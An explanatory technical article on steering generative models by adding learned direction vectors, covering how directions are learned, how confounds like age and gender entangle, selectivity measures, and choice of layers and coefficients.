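# Steering generative models with learned directions and testing what else changes

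## Steering directions, target attributes and selectivity

A generative model is a program, usually a neural network, that produces new images, text or other data resembling the data it learned from. Steering controls such a model without retraining it, by adding a vector to one of the model's internal vectors and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. The added vector, called the steering direction, is learned from data and represents one attribute of the output, such as the age of a face or the sentiment of a sentence. Steering takes little compute because the model's weights don't change, and scaling the direction up or down adjusts the strength of the effect. However, a direction learned for one attribute often changes others.

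In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) learned a direction that made computer-generated faces look older, but it also tended to make them look more male. Age was the target attribute, the property the researchers wanted to change, and gender was an off-target attribute, which they wanted to leave alone. Two attributes are entangled when steering only one of them also changes the other.

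### The formula

In almost every version of the method, steering is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the vector the model would use without steering, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers from which it computes its output. The steering direction v is a list of the same length, and the steering coefficient α is a single number. Steering multiplies every entry of v by α and adds the result to the matching entry of h. The model then continues from the new vector, h′. *PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares h, v and α to a starting point, a heading and a distance on a map.

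If v is an age direction that points toward "older", then α = 0 returns the original face, a positive α ages it, and a negative α makes it younger. Doubling α doubles the shift along v, but not necessarily the visible change. Values of α are not comparable between studies that use different units. Shen and colleagues give v a length of 1, so their α is a distance, while Li and colleagues measure α in multiples of the gap between two contrasting examples.

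To explain why adding a vector should change an attribute smoothly, Shen and colleagues assume that a flat boundary divides the space of input vectors into a "young" side and an "old" side, and that a face's age score is proportional to its distance from that boundary. If n is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, the score for an input vector h is λ(n·h), where λ is a positive constant and n·h is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Replacing h with h + αn changes the score to λ(n·h) + λα, an increase of λα for any starting face.

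The same algebra shows how a side effect can arise. Suppose gender has its own boundary, with perpendicular vector m. Adding αn changes the gender score in proportion to α(m·n), which is zero only if m and n are perpendicular. Otherwise, aging a face also moves it toward one side of the gender boundary.

### Three places to add a direction

The faces came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. The generator in a GAN turns a list of random numbers (512 in this study) into an image. A second network learns to tell generated images from real photographs, which forces the generator to improve. The same list gives the same face, and a slightly different list gives a slightly different face, so steering means adding the age direction to the list before the generator runs. The shift toward male looks probably comes from the training data. Age, gender and eyeglasses are highly correlated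 in the celebrity photographs used to train PGGAN, one of the generators, and Shen and colleagues found very similar correlations in the faces it generated.

Most image generators today start from a written prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word, and the generator uses this text embedding to build the picture from random noise. Adding a direction to the text embedding can give finer control than changing the words. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) points out that no continuous series of descriptions leads from "person" to "old person". Scaling the direction by a coefficient can produce the steps in between.

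Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, add their direction only to the vectors of selected words, such as "man" in a prompt about a man. They also show an age direction that changes gender. Their example prompts for that direction paired young women with old men, so the difference between "young" and "old" included the difference between women and men. Prompts about a young person and an old person gave a cleaner direction. The gender change came from the examples here, but in PGGAN it came at least partly from what the generator had learned about faces, and the images alone would not show which cause was responsible.

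Language models offer a third place to add a steering direction. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, called an activation, at each token position. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer. They then added a multiple of the difference while the model processed another prompt. When the prompt was "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model continued with a compliment.

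In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found directions in a chatbot's activations for the age and gender of the *user*, which the model infers from the conversation. Adding the direction for an older adult made the answers suit an older user. To check this, they asked GPT-4 to match the answers in each pair to the user ages they were steered toward. This tests only whether the target attribute changed, so the steering would pass even if it had also changed the user's inferred gender.

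### The linear representation hypothesis

An attribute such as age may not correspond to a direction. The conjecture that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) informally states the hypothesis as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space.

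The idea that attributes correspond to directions predates the name "linear representation hypothesis". In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that, among the vectors a network had learned for words, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same gender direction connected both pairs. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, credit Radford and colleagues with using similar arithmetic to change an attribute of a generated image in 2015. A direction for smiles followed in 2016. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, developed the account of flat boundaries that the 2020 study extended. In language models, work from 2020 and 2022 altered activations using a separate classifier or a new optimization for each vector, while Turner and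 colleagues obtained their vectors by subtraction in 2023. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common after a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 2 new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

The idea that networks represent features as directions is popular but not settled. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which *all* the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which *some* are. The strong version is false. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has many supporting examples but is very hard to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

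How well a linear classifier can read a feature from a network's activations also depends on how the feature is described. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations were right only 62–75% of the time when they labelled the stone on a square as black or white, but reached 99% when they labelled it as "mine" or "yours". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one.

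Steering requires much less than the general claim. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the hypothesis the basis for steering vectors but notes that partial satisfaction is often enough. Making faces look older, for example, requires it to hold only for one attribute, at one place in one model, over some range of α. Li and colleagues also treat linear steering as an approximation that holds locally and depends on the model. This is consistent with the GAN faces, where small steps change one attribute of the same person and large steps produce a different person. The usable range of coefficients is where the target changes visibly and the output remains coherent.

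### Reading an attribute and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts an attribute from activations. An accurate probe for age shows that the activations contain information about age, but not that the model uses it, as Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) stress in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade the claims researchers make about features and place a successful probe near the bottom of the scale. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behavior.

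The best direction for reading an attribute from activations may also be a poor one to add to them. Suppose, as an invented example, that activations have only two entries, and both are on average one unit higher for old faces than for young ones. Among faces of the same age, the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. A good probe should give the first entry more weight because the second is noisier. If the two vary independently, the standard recipe divides each entry's difference in averages by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 0.01. These weights are excellent for reading age, but adding them as a vector to a young face moves the first entry and barely changes the second, so the face is only half changed. Adding the plain difference between the old and young averages moves both entries.

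Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the directions that are best for reading an attribute are also best for steering it. They built a graded series of directions from the variance-adjusted kind to the plain difference of averages, and used each one to read and to steer truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. To keep differences in steering strength from skewing the results, they compared directions at strengths that disturbed each model's predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount. In all six combinations of model and target, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for reading. When they repeated the comparison at other layers, this held in 59 of 60 cases.

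Chen and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale. One set of their probes predicted the user's age with 98% accuracy, and steering with it succeeded on 90% of questions. A second set, trained on activations from a different point in the conversation, was 96% accurate, but steering with it succeeded on every question. The difference in steering was only three answers out of 30, but the second set was also less accurate and better for steering on gender, education and socioeconomic status.

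### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues name two requirements for an intervention on one attribute. *Completeness* is how fully the intervention changes the target attribute, and *selectivity* is the degree to which it leaves everything else unchanged.

Completeness and selectivity are measured with validation probes, which are classifiers independent of the ones that guide the intervention. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's probabilities for the target attribute after the intervention and the intended probabilities. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of how far an off-target attribute's probabilities moved to the farthest they could have moved.

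The age direction can illustrate both measures with made-up numbers. After steering, the probe gives a face a 90% probability of being old, where the aim was 100%, so completeness is 0.9. The probability of "male" has also gone from 50% to 80%. It moved by 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, so selectivity is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An intervention that did nothing would score a perfect 1 on selectivity but fail on completeness, so Canby and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the two, here about 0.55. In their experiments on the grammatical number of nouns in a small language model, every method showed a trade-off between completeness and selectivity.

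*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter, all-or-nothing definition. It defines "causal selectivity" as Pr(z | ℓ + αℓₘ) = Pr(z | ℓ), which means that adding any multiple of the direction ℓₘ for attribute m to the model's representation ℓ does not change the probability of another attribute z at all. An age direction that also makes faces more male does not meet this ideal.

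Selectivity is measured only against the attributes that researchers thought to check. A direction that leaves gender unchanged can still add eyeglasses, and sometimes steering changes something that few people would have thought to check. When Chen and colleagues steered their chatbot toward representing the user as having low socioeconomic status and asked about travel to Hawaii, it replied that there were no direct flights, although it had offered them before steering.

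In the probing literature, following Hewitt and Liang, "selectivity" instead means the gap between a probe's performance on a real property and its performance on a nonsense one. This describes the probe, and a probe that scores well on it could still supply a steering direction that changes gender along with age.

### One face and many faces

"The age direction makes faces look more male" is a population-level claim about the distribution of outputs over many inputs. Researchers can test it by drawing many random input vectors, generating each face with and without the direction, scoring both versions for gender, and averaging the differences. The claim means that this average leans toward male, though some faces may not change and a few may move the other way.

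A single example proves little about what a steering direction changes. A young woman may turn into an old man by chance, and a row of pictures in which a woman ages and remains a woman may have been picked as the best of fifty. Shen and colleagues also print rows of pictures, but their better evidence comes from re-scoring 2,000 generated images, where increasing age also raised the gender score in PGGAN. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) compares prompts over many random seeds, the numbers that fix an image generator's starting noise. Averaging over seeds shrinks stray traits, and traits that appear consistently count as associations the model has learned.

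Anthropic researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and steering with it made the model talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) then quantitatively tested 29 directions related to social bias and political ideology, with mixed results. Steering with one direction, which responded to discussions of gender bias, raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% across the range of strengths that left its general abilities mostly intact. It also raised the age-bias score by 13%, a side effect that more examples like the bridge would not have revealed.

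An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If an age direction pushed half of all faces toward male and the other half equally far toward female, the average change in gender would be zero, and the direction would look perfectly selective even though it changed the gender of every face. Detecting this requires measuring the change in each face as well as the mean.

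## Learning a direction that carries one attribute

Most methods for learning a steering direction start from two sets of examples, one with the target attribute and one without, such as old faces and young faces. The methods differ in how they turn the vectors that represent those examples into a single direction v.

### Difference of means

The simplest recipe averages the vectors in each set and subtracts one average from the other. If the examples come in N pairs, this equals the average difference within a pair:

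v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

In pair i, hᵢ⁺ is the vector for the example with the attribute and hᵢ⁻ is the vector for the one without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses a common version of this method for language models, in which both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. For example, when the attribute is a preference for immediate rewards, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The model processes the question once with the letter of the impatient answer appended and once with the letter of the patient one. The activations at the answer letter are hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻, and v is the average of hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ over 250 such pairs.

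The recipe needs contrasting examples but no training. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for it. Of all the single vectors we could add to every hᵢ⁻, the mean difference brings the results closest to the corresponding hᵢ⁺ in mean squared distance, because an average minimizes the mean squared distance to the vectors it averages. This is true of any data, but it concerns distances between activations, not the model's outputs. The mean difference also reproduces everything that differs on average between the two sets, whether or not we want it to.

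Im and Li then compared recipes on seven behaviors of a chat model with 7 billion parameters, steering at the same layer and tuning the coefficient separately for each recipe. Difference of means was the most accurate on all seven. When they steered toward refusal, for example, it reached 90% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, compared with 80% for a classifier's direction and 64% for a principal component.

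### The normal vector of a linear classifier

A linear classifier sorts examples by the sign of w·h + b, where w is a learned vector and b is a learned number. The vector w is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the classes and, scaled to length 1, can serve as the steering direction. This method needs labelled examples, but they need not be paired. The classifier's accuracy on new examples shows whether the attribute can be read linearly from h.

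Shen and colleagues found their face directions this way in 2020:

1. They trained a network on labelled celebrity photographs to score images for attributes such as age, gender, smile and eyeglasses.
2. They generated 500,000 faces from random input vectors and scored each one. They needed so many partly because faces with eyeglasses were rare.
3. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. This removed ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged faces, which the scoring network may get wrong.
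4. They fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes, on the input vectors of 70% of these faces.
5. They tested the boundary on the other 30%.

In PGGAN, every boundary was over 95% accurate on the held-out faces and over 75% accurate on the 480,000 faces that step 3 had left out. The higher figure makes the boundaries look better than they are, because the held-out faces were extreme cases too. The lower figure includes the ambiguous faces, where some of the errors may be the scoring network's. Neither figure measures whether the age direction also carries gender.

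The method also works for attributes that no existing network can score. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 faulty images by hand, fitted an SVM, and used its normal vector to repair artifacts in other faces.

Classifier directions and differences of means are closely related. Im and Li show that when a classifier's weights start near zero, the first training step moves them roughly along the difference of means, though later steps can move them away from it. The normal vector of an SVM with a very wide margin also runs from one class average to the other.

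### The first principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, implements two versions for paired examples. One applies PCA to the differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and the other applies it to the individual vectors after subtracting each pair's midpoint. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so EasySteer projects both sets of examples onto v and reverses v if the positive examples have the lower average projection.

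Principal components can also be computed from unlabelled vectors, which helps when no contrast set is available. However, the largest variation in the data need not be the target attribute. Im and Li consider an ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. Difference of means returns that vector, but standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which leaves no variation to find. The midpoint version avoids this problem because each pair contributes plus and minus half of the shared difference. In real data for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, Im and Li also found that the positive and negative activations varied along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component.

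### A vector optimized on outputs

None of the recipes so far looks at what the model does after steering. An alternative is to start from a random v, run the model with v in place, measure how far the output is from a chosen target, and adjust v by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed:

v = argmin E[ L(output(h + αv), target) ]

L is the error measure and E is an average over examples. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used a related method called Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). They gave a language model prompts that ended with a person's name and "was born in 19", and learned a direction v for the birth year. Given two people, they replaced the first person's coordinate along v with the second person's, rather than adding αv, and trained v so that the model would then predict the second person's decade of birth.

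Optimizing on outputs takes more computation than averaging, and it requires access to the model's gradients and an error measure that gradient descent can use. Its advantage is that it selects v for its effect on the outputs. However, it can return any vector that reaches the target, so v can have a side effect that goes unnoticed because L doesn't penalize it.

### A feature from a sparse autoencoder

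A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each vector from a few parts drawn from a large learned collection. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, use this form:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)),  ĥ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc turns the input h into a list of feature strengths, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec builds the reconstruction ĥ from these k features, and b is a learned offset. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. Each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature contributes and can serve as a steering direction.

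The Golden Gate Bridge direction came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations. Skierś and colleagues trained theirs on changes to a word's embedding instead. They generated 10,000 images from one prompt, took pairs of images, and computed how the embedding of the main word would have to change to move one image toward the other. With k = 32, the autoencoder broke these changes into separate directions, without anyone naming an attribute beforehand.

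With unsupervised methods, somebody has to work out afterwards what each direction does. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, object that unsupervised methods for GANs in general don't guarantee that the attribute you want is among the directions you get.

### How a confound enters

A confound is an attribute that differs between the two sets of examples along with the target. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the vector for a face is a shared part, plus a if the face is old, plus g if it is male, plus unrelated variation that averages out. If 80% of the old examples and 30% of the young ones are men, the difference of means is

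v = a + (0.8 − 0.3)g = a + 0.5g

Adding the learned direction v makes a face older and also moves it halfway from female to male. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't remove the gender change, because the estimate only gets closer to a + 0.5g, where a is the age direction and g is the direction from female to male.

Classifiers also inherit confounds. Doubinsky and colleagues found that PGGAN's faces with eyeglasses were mostly old men and those without were mostly young women. They used Shen and colleagues' method to learn an eyeglasses direction and tested it on 2,000 faces. It raised the eyeglasses score by 0.39 on average, but also moved the gender score 0.34 toward male and the age score 0.29 toward old.

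In language models the confound can be a topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test on ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples in one dataset were deliberately drawn from a single group of topics. For one method based on averages, the steering score fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306 with skewed ones, and its direction pointed largely along the topic direction (cosine similarity 0.849, where 1 means the same direction). Removing the topic component raised the score under the same skew to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic had caused the loss.

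The confound can also be the answer itself. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model's mistakes fall mostly in one class, a direction computed from its successes and failures will also capture the class label. Steering with it may push the model toward one label without improving its reasoning. The question about 10 dollars would have a similar problem if the impatient answer were always "B".

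### Removing the confound from the examples

The most direct remedy is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the target attribute, like the prompts about a young person and an old person. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to a model's tendency to decline to answer. The prompts in each pair share a template and differ only in the slot with the phrase that should make the model abstain. Earlier work on refusal took its positive and negative examples from separate datasets, which can differ in many ways besides refusal.

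We can't write pairs for a GAN that takes random numbers as input, but we can choose which of its images to learn from. Doubinsky and colleagues labelled generated faces for eyeglasses, gender, smile and age, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. They then drew 1,000 faces, about equally from all 16. About half of the faces with eyeglasses and about half of those without are therefore male, so the difference in gender roughly cancels.

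With the difference of means computed on this sample, the eyeglasses direction changed the gender score by 0.07 instead of 0.34, while its effect on eyeglasses fell only from 0.39 to 0.32. Correcting the original direction by projection was slightly worse, leaving an effect of 0.10 on gender. The difference of means also outperformed an SVM on the balanced data.

The age direction improved less. Its effect on gender fell from 0.31 to 0.13, but its effect on age was only 0.14, so steering with it still changed gender almost as much as age. The remaining effect on gender may come from the generator itself.

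Balanced sampling also requires generating more images as attributes are added, because each attribute doubles the number of combinations and some combinations are rare. Doubinsky and colleagues generated a million PGGAN faces to get their balanced sample of 1,000. When they raised the sample to 10,000, there were too few faces with rare combinations and the entanglement increased again, although drawing the rare faces repeatedly reduced the problem. The method only balances attributes that someone has labeled.

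For text-to-image models, Ekin and Gandelsman combine balanced pairs with a further remedy, which they published in March 2026. An average over all of a prompt's vectors would include words for the background and other objects. They instead average only the tokens that name the attribute:

h̄ᵢ = (1/|Sᵢ|) Σ hᵢⱼ, summed over the tokens j in Sᵢ

Sᵢ is the set of tokens in prompt i that name the attribute, such as "old", and |Sᵢ| is the number of these tokens. A language model writes the prompt pairs and marks these tokens. The direction is the average h̄ of the "old" prompts minus that of the "young" prompts, scaled to length 1. The pairs still need to be balanced even though only these tokens are averaged, because in many text encoders the vector for a word depends on the words around it. The vector for "old" in a prompt about an old man may therefore still contain information about men.

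### Probes that read but do not steer

Even with balanced data, a direction that reads an attribute well may not steer it. Emneby and colleagues explain one way a probe that accurately predicts a number, such as a birth year, can fail completely at steering.

Such a probe assigns a weight to each principal component of the activations, and its prediction is the weighted sum. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit it, gives each component the weight

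w = cov / σ²

where cov is the component's covariance with the target and σ² is the component's variance. Now take a component that has nothing to do with the target. In a sample of n examples its covariance won't be exactly zero, but will typically be about σ·σ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Dividing by σ² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With 10,000 examples and σ_f = 1, a component with σ = 1 gets a weight of about 0.01 by chance, while one with σ = 0.001 gets a weight of about 10. The probe's direction can therefore consist mostly of components that barely vary and that the model doesn't use.

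Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights, which changes the formula to

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

The divisor can no longer fall below λ/n, so the weights of these quiet components shrink toward zero.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, an older open language model, with 8,000 names and birth years. They fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the probe that worked best in the steering test. This test used the same exchange of coordinates as the training of the DAS direction.

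| Direction | Error when reading the birth year | Error in the predicted decade after steering | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicted the birth year best on the data it was fitted to, but steering with it was no better than not steering at all. The ridge probe predicted less accurately but roughly halved the steering error. Its penalty was chosen by a steering test, which favored probes that steer well, but every candidate probe was fitted only to predict the birth year. One of them was still within 26° of a direction trained purely on outputs, which suggests that both directions capture something the model uses.

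A test on new data would have exposed the bad probe here. When Emneby and colleagues held out 20% of the names, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But good prediction on new data doesn't guarantee that a probe can steer the model. In a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the least-squares probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe and still had almost no effect on the output. The study covers only regression probes and one full-sized model, and it leaves the theory for classifiers, which are more common in practice, to future work.

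In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how sensitive a language model's output is to a small step along a direction, for 50 concepts in four models. The output was 26% more sensitive to difference-of-means directions than to directions of the same length from probes, which are classifiers that detect the concept. Most of the sensitivity was in a few dozen directions out of thousands, and these directions varied with the text. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17–118%, depending on the model, and the probes lost only 3% of their accuracy.

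A direction can also predict a behavior without affecting it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a direction that predicted significantly better than chance whether a model would abandon its answer, but removing it from the activations changed nothing. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation (r = −0.002) between a probe's confidence on a medical question and the effect of steering on that question.

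### Checks before steering

Three inexpensive checks can reject a bad direction before anyone generates steered outputs.

**Held-out separation.** Project new positive and negative examples onto v and see how far apart they fall. A common measure is

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the averages of the projected values in the two sets and s⁺² and s⁻² are their variances. Across 36 datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a higher d′ along the difference of means went with larger steering effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way.

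The test examples must be new, because a linear classifier can generally separate even randomly assigned labels when each example has more entries than there are examples. The same study fitted classifiers to 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each, and they separated the activations even for behaviors that steered poorly. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, avoids the problem by fitting directions on one part of the data, checking them on another and steering on a third.

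The cosine similarity between each pair's difference hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ and v shows how closely the differences agree, and the whole distribution is worth checking as well as the average. If the differences point in many directions, v describes few of them, and large differences can cancel in the mean, as *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) notes in a study of a model that generates particle-collision data. Over the 36 datasets, higher agreement predicted better steering.

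However, agreement is easy to inflate. Adding instructions to the contrasting prompts in the language-model study made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered about as well as before. The instructions' shared wording may have produced some of the agreement. A confound can also inflate agreement. If every pair contrasts an old man with a young woman, the differences may agree almost perfectly on a direction that mixes age and gender.

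**Stability under resampling.** Refitting the direction on random subsets of the data and comparing the results shows how stable it is. In the language-model study, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs for most datasets. This somewhat overstates the stability because each subset was part of the 500. Comparing two halves with no shared examples is a stricter test. A direction that varies a lot needs more data or a stronger penalty. A confounded direction can still be stable, so it also helps to count how often each off-target attribute occurs in the positive and negative examples before fitting.

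## Choosing where to add the direction and how strongly

Applying the formula h′ = h + αv requires choosing which of the model's many vectors to use as h and how large to make α. These choices depend on each other, because a value of α that barely changes the output at one layer can turn it into gibberish at another.

### Layers and embedding spaces

In a language model, each layer adds its result to the activation it receives and passes the sum on. A vector added at layer 15 therefore reaches every later layer but doesn't change the earlier ones. Each layer needs its own v, computed from that layer's activations.

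The best layer differs between attributes and between models. For refusal, *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found it at layer 20 in a Qwen model, layer 10 in a Llama model and layer 8 in a Mistral model. For sentiment, the best layers were 21, 16 and 15, in the same order. A layer copied from another study is only a starting point, so most researchers try many. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 layers with five coefficients each, or 110 runs for every combination of model and behavior.

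Hundia and colleagues also tested a shortcut. They ranked the layers by d′, the measure of how far apart positive and negative examples fall along v, and tried only the top three, which takes 15 runs. Calculating d′ at every layer adds almost no computation, because learning v already requires the activations. On multiple-choice questions about five behaviors in three models, the best of these three layers gave a median of 97% of the improvement from the full search, and the top layer alone gave 83%. When the models wrote free text, the top three still gave a median of 90–100%, depending on which token positions supplied the activations for v.

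The shortcut did poorly in some cases, which the medians do not show. For hallucination in Gemma 2, steering at the best of the three layers raised the score from 32% to 76%, but the full search reached 96%. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1, the shortcut lowered the score from 86% to 82%, although that is a difference of only two answers out of 50.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) narrows the search in stages instead. It scans all layers at α = −1 and α = +1, finds the layer with the largest difference in behavior, and then tries nine coefficients at each of the nine layers around it. It chooses the layer with the largest combined gain from positive and negative steering. Both methods rank layers only by the target attribute, so the layer they pick may not be the most selective one.

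StyleGAN, another face generator that Shen and colleagues studied, feeds its latent embedding into all 18 of its layers, so researchers can add a direction at only some of them. Adding the pose direction at the first two layers raised the pose score by 0.42, compared with 0.51 for all 18. Adding the smile direction at the first two layers raised the smile score by only 0.02, but adding it at the next two raised the score by 0.32, and at the two after that by 0.24. Adding either direction at the last ten layers had almost no effect on its attribute.

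StyleGAN also has two embedding spaces. It converts a vector of random numbers in one space, Z, into a vector in another, W, which it passes to its layers. Steering works in both spaces, but the age direction raised the gender score by 0.18 in Z and only 0.03 in W. Its effect on eyeglasses fell less, from 0.32 in Z to 0.20 in W. Choosing a different space can therefore remove much of a side effect without changing how v is computed.

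### Token positions

A text embedding has one vector per token, and the direction can be added to all of them or only some. Ekin and Gandelsman compared three options. They used DreamSim, a network that estimates how different two images look to people, to measure how much each edit changed the image.

Steering every token changed the images by a distance of 0.34, compared with 0.20 for selected tokens and 0.06 for the first token alone. ΔVQA, which measures how much better the image matches the requested attribute after the edit, was 0.44 for all tokens, 0.38 for selected tokens and 0.15 for the first token. Steering the first token changed the images least because it produced little of the requested edit. Steering all tokens produced about 16% more of the requested edit than steering selected tokens, but changed the images 70% more.

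A small language model selects the word that names the attribute if the prompt contains one, such as "sad" in "a sad man", and the main noun otherwise. *SAEdit* (2025) likewise changes only the vector of the word it edits, such as "woman". It also reuses the original image's starting noise, so that any difference in the result comes from the edit.

In language models, where to add the direction depends on the kind of output. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so Hundia and colleagues added the direction at the bracket just before it. In free text, the attribute has to persist over many tokens. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) adds the direction at every position, while *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds it only at the last token during generation. A coefficient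 tuned for one of these choices may not suit the other. Later tokens depend on the activations at all earlier positions, so steering a hundred positions can affect the output much more strongly than steering one with the same α.

### Units of the steering coefficient

Suppose the activations at some layer have a typical length of 80, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One team scales its direction to length 1 and adds it at 0.1 of the typical activation length, which is a vector of length 8. Another team keeps its direction at its original length of 12 and multiplies it by α = 0.67, which also gives a vector of length about 8. If the two directions point the same way, the teams have made the same intervention, even though one reports a strength of 0.1 and the other reports 0.67.

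| Convention | Length added at α = 1 | α needed to add a length of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction at its original length (12) | 12 | 0.67 |
| Direction scaled to length 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Fraction of the typical activation length (80) | 80 | 0.1 |

Coefficients from different papers are therefore not comparable unless we know the length of v and the typical length of h. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), researchers conventionally report raw coefficients without adjusting for the model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), for example, tried coefficients up to 500 in a Qwen model and up to 5,000 in a Gemma model, because Qwen's activations were shorter at the chosen layer.

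*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* used steering coefficients of 8–14 in Llama and 200–1,200 in Gemma. It attributes the difference mainly to the lengths of the vectors in the two models' sparse autoencoders. But its formula divides each vector by its length before multiplying by the coefficient, so those lengths cancel. Longer activation vectors in Gemma seem a more likely reason.

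The same problem arises inside a single model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used one set of coefficients at layers 22 and 24 of a small model. Activations had a length of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. Because the study scaled its interventions by this length, the same coefficients produced interventions about 2.5 times larger at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. A reader who saw only the coefficients might have concluded that the directions at layer 24 don't work.

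A simple conversion puts most additive methods on one scale:

relative strength = |α| × (length of v) / (length of h)

Both teams in the example have a relative strength of 0.1. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses each activation's own length instead of a typical length, so the relative strength is the same for long and short activations.

The same relative strength can have different effects, however. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model toward treating scenes as threatening. The average difference between the model's activations for threatening and neutral scenes had a length of 33–59, while the activations themselves had lengths of 244–391. At a relative strength of 1, steering would have added about seven times the difference that real scenes produce. The study therefore made α = 1 equal to one such difference. This unit is easy to interpret,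 but readers need both lengths to compare the result with those of other studies.

### Angle and length

Even after this conversion, α affects both the length and the direction of an activation. Adding a vector of length 40 at right angles to an activation of length 80 increases its length to √(80² + 40²) ≈ 89 and turns it by arctan(40/80) ≈ 27 degrees. If the added vector pointed partly along the activation, it would turn the activation less and lengthen it more. A fixed α therefore turns some tokens' activations more than others.

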